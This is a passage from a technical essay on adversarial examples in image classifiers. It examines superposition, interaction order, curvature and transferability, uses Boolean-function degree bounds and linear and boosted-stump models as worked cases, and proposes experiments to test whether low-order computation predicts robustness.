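where W is the matrix of the first layer and w_j and w_k are the directions in which the second layer reads the two classes. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the features did not overlap, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no successes.

They then changed how often features appeared together in the training data. With independent features, networks trained from different random starts arranged the directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features came in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single cyclic pattern linked all the classes, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Rotating all the directions together leaves the best perturbation unchanged, so only the angles between them matter.

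These results are hard to reconcile with any strong version of the interaction account. The network is linear, so its logits are sums, and every interaction in them is zero in both the input game and the perturbation game. Attacks still succeed, and they transfer anywhere from almost never to almost always. Measuring interactions on the loss instead would add curvature from the softmax, but a measurement on the source model alone can't show whether the target model's features are arranged the same way.

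Superposition could produce interactions in real networks because they apply thresholds. Gorton and Lewis point out that networks can learn negative biases that suppress small amounts of interference until the total grows too large. Suppose ten perturbation units each add 0.1 of interference and a ReLU passes on only the amount above 0.8. The first eight units have no effect, and two units interact only when exactly seven others are present. Their interaction therefore has order 7, near the top of the range from 0 to 8. If each unit adds 0.2 instead, the interaction has order 3. High-order interaction could thus be a symptom of superposition, with the order depending on the strength of the attack.

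### Does superposition matter in image classifiers?

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition affects robustness, and whether robustness affects superposition, in toy networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it, except for a dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest. The way features overlap therefore seems to matter, as well as how many there are.

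Gorton and Lewis's evidence for real networks is indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18s with different degrees of adversarial training. At the same sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They say they can't think of another explanation, but one possibility is that robust networks produce simpler activity, with most of its variation in a few directions. Such activity would be easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap.

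They also found that PGD raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. They compared attacked images only with clean ones, not with images containing random noise of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the increase comes from interference and how much from giving the autoencoder unfamiliar inputs.

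Stevinson and colleagues also trained more realistic models, vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. They measured the correlation between how much the class directions in the output layer overlap and how much a perturbation changes each class's score, leaving out the original class and the one the attack reached. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero, also raised the correlation in models without a narrow layer. As it cut the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

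Part of this trend probably follows from the geometry. A successful attack has to move the last layer's activity at least partly from the old class's direction toward the new one's. In two dimensions, few other movements are possible, so the angles between class directions nearly determine the effects on the other classes. The correlation is low in the ten-dimensional case, where there are enough dimensions for all ten classes. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are still easy to fool, so overlap between class directions in the last layer can't be the main reason for their vulnerability. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but these experiments don't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

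### An experiment to separate interaction from curvature

Most of these accounts can be true together, because they concern different steps. Data contain faint predictive patterns, often in fine detail. Networks store many of them in overlapping directions, and networks trained on similar data may overlap them in similar ways, which would align their gradients. Curvature then determines how well a perturbation made with one network's gradient keeps working when the model changes. Interactions between image regions could describe how the perturbation's damage appears in the output. Zhang, Wang and colleagues claim that reducing interactions is the essential reason transfer improves, but this doesn't fit, because transfer can change completely in a network whose logits have no interactions.

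Interaction might still provide information that curvature doesn't. For example, a perturbation might have two units, δ₁ and δ₂, both equal to 1. If it raises the loss by δ₁δ₂, the loss rises by 1, the slope of the loss along the perturbation changes by 2, and the units have an interaction of 1. If it raises the loss by δ₁² instead, the rise and the change in slope are the same, but the interaction is zero. Average curvature along the perturbation can't distinguish these cases.

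The most useful experiment would create the same contrast on real networks. For each photograph, an experimenter would use one source model to make many perturbations with the same length, the same increase in the source's loss and the same change in slope, δ · [∇L(x + δ) − ∇L(x)]. The perturbations would differ in how much of the change in slope comes from interaction between grid cells and how much from curvature inside them. The experimenter would then test them on several target models, compare only perturbations of the same photograph, and record how well each one aligns with the target's gradient.

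If perturbations with more interaction between cells transfer worse at equal curvature and alignment, then the way parts of a perturbation combine affects transfer independently of both. If they transfer equally well, the negative correlation between interaction and transfer is a result about curvature, which takes less computation to measure.

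## Whether low-order computation implies robustness

Ren et al. and Deng et al. connect low-order interactions with robustness, but their evidence comes from particular networks and doesn't establish whether low order alone makes a model hard to attack. We can settle this by calculation for simple functions.

### Why low order might help

Joint effects can amplify small changes. If a score contains the product of ten factors and an attacker raises each by 1%, the product rises by about 10%. With a hundred factors, it rises by about 170%. The number of possible joint effects also grows quickly with their size. For example, 256 patches form 32,640 pairs but nearly 175 million sets of four. A model that uses only small sets therefore gives an attacker fewer joint effects to exploit and less amplification from each.

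Computer scientists have proved a version of this for Boolean functions, whose inputs and output each take two values. Every Boolean function f equals exactly one polynomial in which no variable is squared. The degree of f, written deg(f), is the number of variables in the polynomial's largest product. If each input records whether a region is visible (1) or masked (0), the coefficients are the Harsanyi dividends, so the degree is the size of the largest set with a nonzero dividend.

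The sensitivity s(f) is the largest number of inputs that can each alter the output on their own from a single starting point. Block sensitivity, bs(f), counts groups instead. It is the largest number of non-overlapping groups such that flipping every member of any one group alters the output. A single input is also a group, so s(f) is never larger than bs(f). Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, cites a bound due to Tal:

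bs(f) ≤ deg(f)².

Even if a function of degree 2 has a thousand inputs, at most four of them can change its output on their own from any given starting point. Huang proved a lower bound on sensitivity, s(f) ≥ √deg(f), so a function of high degree must be sensitive at some starting point.

Tal's bound requires the output to be exactly 0 or 1 for every combination of inputs. It also uses the exact degree, so even a tiny dividend for the set of all n inputs raises the degree to n. *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (2020) relaxes the second condition by proving that bs(f) ≤ 5d², where d is the lowest degree of any polynomial that stays within 1/3 of f.

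The restriction to two output values is harder to drop, because the sum of a thousand inputs has degree 1 but depends on all of them. For scores between −1 and 1, *On the sum of the L1 influences of bounded functions* (2014) notes a weaker limit, that the total influence (the sum of the inputs' average squared effects) is at most the degree. This limit is on an average over all starting points, so it doesn't limit how much the score can change at the worst one.

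### Low degree also makes short attacks possible

Even for Boolean functions, the bound limits only how many single-bit flips can change the output. The function f = x₁ has degree 1, but flipping x₁ always changes its output.

Low degree guarantees that a short attack exists. For any starting point of a non-constant function, let B be a smallest group of inputs whose joint flip changes the answer. After that flip, undoing any one member of B must restore the original answer, because otherwise the remaining members would form a smaller group that changes it. The altered point therefore has at least as many sensitive inputs as B has members, so B has at most s(f) members, and s(f) is at most deg(f)². For a function of degree 2, four flips are always enough to change the answer, however many inputs the function has.

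A majority vote among 101 yes/no inputs has degree 101, the highest possible. When the vote is 51 to 50, flipping any one of the 51 inputs in the majority changes the result. But when all the inputs agree, an attacker has to flip 51 of them to change it. The function is robust in that case because it spreads the decision over many inputs, which a low-degree Boolean function cannot do.

### Random changes and chosen ones

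Low degree does protect against random flips. Suppose each input flips independently with probability η. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, a product of k inputs coded as ±1 then has a correlation of (1 − 2η)ᵏ with its original value. If 1% of inputs flip, the correlation is 0.82 for ten inputs and 0.13 for a hundred. It follows that a Boolean function of degree d changes its answer with probability at most

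½ · [1 − (1 − 2η)ᵈ],

averaged over all starting points. With 1% flips, this is about 2% for degree 2 and 9% for degree 10. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, prove a version with the square of the maximum sensitivity in place of d.

In the other direction, *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a lemma that a Boolean function whose output rarely changes under random bit flips must be mostly low-degree. So for random flips, low degree and robustness are nearly equivalent.

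An attacker chooses the change, though, and a function that resists nearly all random changes may still fail under a chosen one. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) addresses this by modifying the classifier. It starts with a classifier that outputs the sign of a degree-k polynomial and estimates how often random noise would change the answer at each point. Wherever this estimate is at most 0.1, the modified classifier gives the same answer everywhere within a distance r of that point. The original classifier does not have this guarantee and may still have adversarial examples close to such a point.

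### A linear classifier with no interactions

Pixel values vary continuously, and for continuous inputs a model can have no interactions at all and still be easy to attack. A linear classifier computes the score

z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ.

In a linear model, masking a region changes the score z by the same amount whatever else is visible, so interactions of every order are zero. The best attack moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by ε · Σ|wᵢ|.

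A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the attack shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Choosing the direction of each change at random would typically shift the score by 0.017, about 55 times less. If an image's score is 0.9 from the decision boundary, the attack therefore always changes its classification, while random noise of the same size almost never does.

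In the decomposition of the output, the attack's whole effect is in the single-region terms, which Ren and colleagues leave out. With 256 patches, the attack changes each patch's term by less than 0.004, but the changes are all in the same direction and add up to the full effect. Measuring their sum in a real network would take little compute, since it requires only one output per patch for each of the clean and attacked images.

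Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this kind of linear behaviour is the main reason neural networks are vulnerable. According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), they concluded that even a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

Deep networks are less linear than this explanation assumes. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses more of them than a path in a random direction. Interactions may therefore contribute to real attacks, and the linear classifier shows only that removing them isn't enough to make a model robust.

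Robustness also depends on the size of the effects. Another linear classifier might put a weight of 1 on a single input that is 0 for one class and 1 for the other, with the boundary at 0.5. It has no interactions either, but an attack with an ε of 8/255 shifts its score by only about 0.03, far less than the 0.5 needed to change the answer.

### A high-order function that small changes cannot alter

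Conversely, a function of the highest possible order can resist every small change. Let each of n inputs be +1 or −1, and let f be the product of their signs. Masking sets an input to 0, whose sign is 0, so f is zero unless every input is visible. The only nonzero dividend is therefore that of the full set, and pairs interact only at order n − 2. But an attacker who changes each input by less than 1 cannot change any sign, so f stays the same. The usual perturbation limit of 8/255 is about 0.063 on this scale.

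Let g be the product of the inputs themselves rather than of their signs. Since 1, −1 and 0 are equal to their own signs, f and g agree on the original input and on every masked version of it, so all their interactions are identical. With 256 inputs whose product is 1, moving each by 0.063 toward zero leaves f at 1 but reduces g to less than a ten-millionth. The sign of g does not change, but if g were part of a larger score, its contribution would almost disappear.

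The same trick works at low order: on inputs of ±1, replacing each xᵢ in the linear classifier with its sign leaves all the dividends unchanged but makes the score immune to changes smaller than 1. So we cannot determine whether a function is robust by measuring its interactions on the clean input, whether the function is low-order or high-order. Interactions depend on the outputs for masked versions of the image, and the function may behave quite differently in the small box around the unmasked image that an attack searches.

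### Guarantees about masking

Limiting a model's response to masking gives some guarantees, but only about masking. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, prove that explanations identifying the parts of an input responsible for a prediction are stable if the model's output changes only slowly as features are masked. They smooth the model to meet this condition.

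*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging a model's output over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ multiplies the Harsanyi dividend of a set T by λ^|T|. Like input dropout, this smoothing therefore weakens the joint effects of large sets most.

Stability here is the probability that a prediction stays the same when a few more randomly chosen features are added to the model's input. If stability is at least 1 − Q/γ before smoothing, it is at least 1 − λQ/γ afterwards. In these bounds, γ is how much the score can change without changing the prediction, and Q depends on the dividends. In tests on ImageNet photographs divided into 196 patches, mild smoothing (λ of at least 0.5) generally improved stability, most clearly for ResNets.

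The guarantee doesn't show that reducing high-order effects makes a model more robust, because smoothing multiplies even a single feature's effect by λ, which is enough to produce the guarantee's factor of λ. The theorem also uses the same margin before and after smoothing, although smoothing can shrink the margin. Jin and colleagues themselves distinguish removing features from the continuous perturbations usually studied in research on adversarial robustness.

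### Additive models under attack

Boosted decision stumps are a practical example of models with no interactions. A stump compares one input, such as a pixel, with a threshold and outputs one of two numbers. Boosting adds up many stumps, so the total score is a sum of functions of single inputs. Because no input affects what another contributes, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, could find the worst attack exactly. They worked out the most harmful change to each input separately and added up the results. Their robustness figures for stumps therefore don't depend on the strength of any particular attack.

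They also tested boosted trees of depth 4. A path through such a tree makes at most four comparisons, so each joint effect involves at most four inputs. The table gives the percentage of test examples that each model misclassifies under the worst permitted change. "Robust" models were trained to reduce the worst-case loss or, for trees, an upper bound on it.

| Task and ε | Ordinary stumps | Ordinary trees | Robust stumps | Robust trees |
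|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2 or 6 (0.3) | 99.9 | 89.6 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| Breast cancer (0.3) | 98.5 | 81.0 | 10.9 | 6.6 |
| Sandals or sneakers (0.1) | 100 | 99.8 | 10.8 | 8.0 |
| Speed limit 30 or 70 (8/255) | 53.7 | 31.4 | 27.6 | 20.9 |
| Diabetes (0.05) | 54.5 | 55.2 | 31.8 | 35.7 |

On the handwritten digits, stumps with ordinary training misclassified 1.7% of clean images and 99.9% of attacked ones. Robust training reduced the error under attack to 9.2% without adding any interactions. Trees were harder to attack than stumps on six of the paper's eight two-class tasks with ordinary training, and on seven with robust training. Trees also fit the data more flexibly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of interactions, but it doesn't support a rule that fewer interactions mean more robustness. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) states the opposite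 hypothesis in its title.

The trees' thresholds help explain the gain from robust training. More than 80% of the pixels in the digit images are exactly 0 or 1. Ordinary trees often placed their thresholds close to 0 or 1, where a change of 0.3 easily moves a pixel across. Robust trees almost always placed them between 0.3 and 0.7, where the same change does not move most pixels across. If masking also sets pixels to 0 or 1, moving a threshold from 0.01 to 0.5 does not change the dividends for images made only of 0s and 1s, but it prevents an attacker from moving a pixel across the threshold by raising it from 0 to 0.3.

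### What would make order a usable marker

These examples show that low-order computation does not guarantee robustness, but interaction order could still be a useful statistical marker of it. Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, and those that rely on low-order interactions may usually be more robust. Testing this would require measuring interaction order in many networks, with different architectures and training methods, and checking whether it predicts their robustness to strong attacks, including attacks adapted to each defence.

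Adversarially trained networks differ from standard ones in both interactions and robustness, so a correlation across a mix of both might only reflect that difference. Interaction order should also predict robustness within each group. Almost all standard networks have near-zero accuracy under attack at the usual ε of 8/255, so the size of the smallest successful perturbation would be a better measure of their robustness.

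Order should also improve on the estimate of robustness that gradients already give, or there is little reason to measure it. For a linear classifier with two classes, the smallest ε that changes the answer is exactly the distance of the score from the boundary divided by Σ|wᵢ|. In the CIFAR-10 example, this is 0.9/30.72, or about 7.5/255. For a deep network, dividing the gap between the top two class scores by the summed absolute gradient of that gap gives a similar but rougher estimate, because the gradient changes as the input changes.

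Accuracy also has to be controlled for, because a model that has failed to learn can be insensitive to input changes. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained transformers on Boolean functions, using inputs with random errors but correct labels. For some functions, the transformers settled on a less sensitive function than the correct one. Across 3,200 random functions, they tended to do worse the more the correct function's sensitivity exceeded that of the best predictor for the noisy data.

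Deng and colleagues came closest to testing order itself by training perceptrons toward interactions of chosen orders, but their test does not meet these conditions. Research on other markers is slightly further along. The thesis *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) proposes a "spectral robustness score" and examines its correlation with other measures of robustness.

Vasudeva and colleagues measured the sensitivity of image classifiers by adding Gaussian noise to one patch at a time and recording how often the prediction changed. On CIFAR-10 images, the prediction changed 37% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 8% for ResNet-18, but at most 0.5% for two vision transformers with similar training accuracy. The transformers were also more accurate on almost all kinds of corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones.

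They then trained one of the transformers to be less sensitive, either by adding noise to the training images or by penalising changes in the output when one patch was noisy. Accuracy on corrupted images improved, particularly for noise and blur. This is better evidence than the comparison between architectures, which differ in many other ways. However, some of the gain on noisy images is unsurprising after training with noise.

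None of these tests used adversarial attacks, which can still defeat a transformer completely, as Sumiyasu and colleagues found with Swin-T. An experimenter could apply the same two-step design to interaction order, using strong attacks instead of corruptions. In the second step, they would change a network's interaction order while keeping its accuracy and gradient size the same, and check whether its robustness changed.
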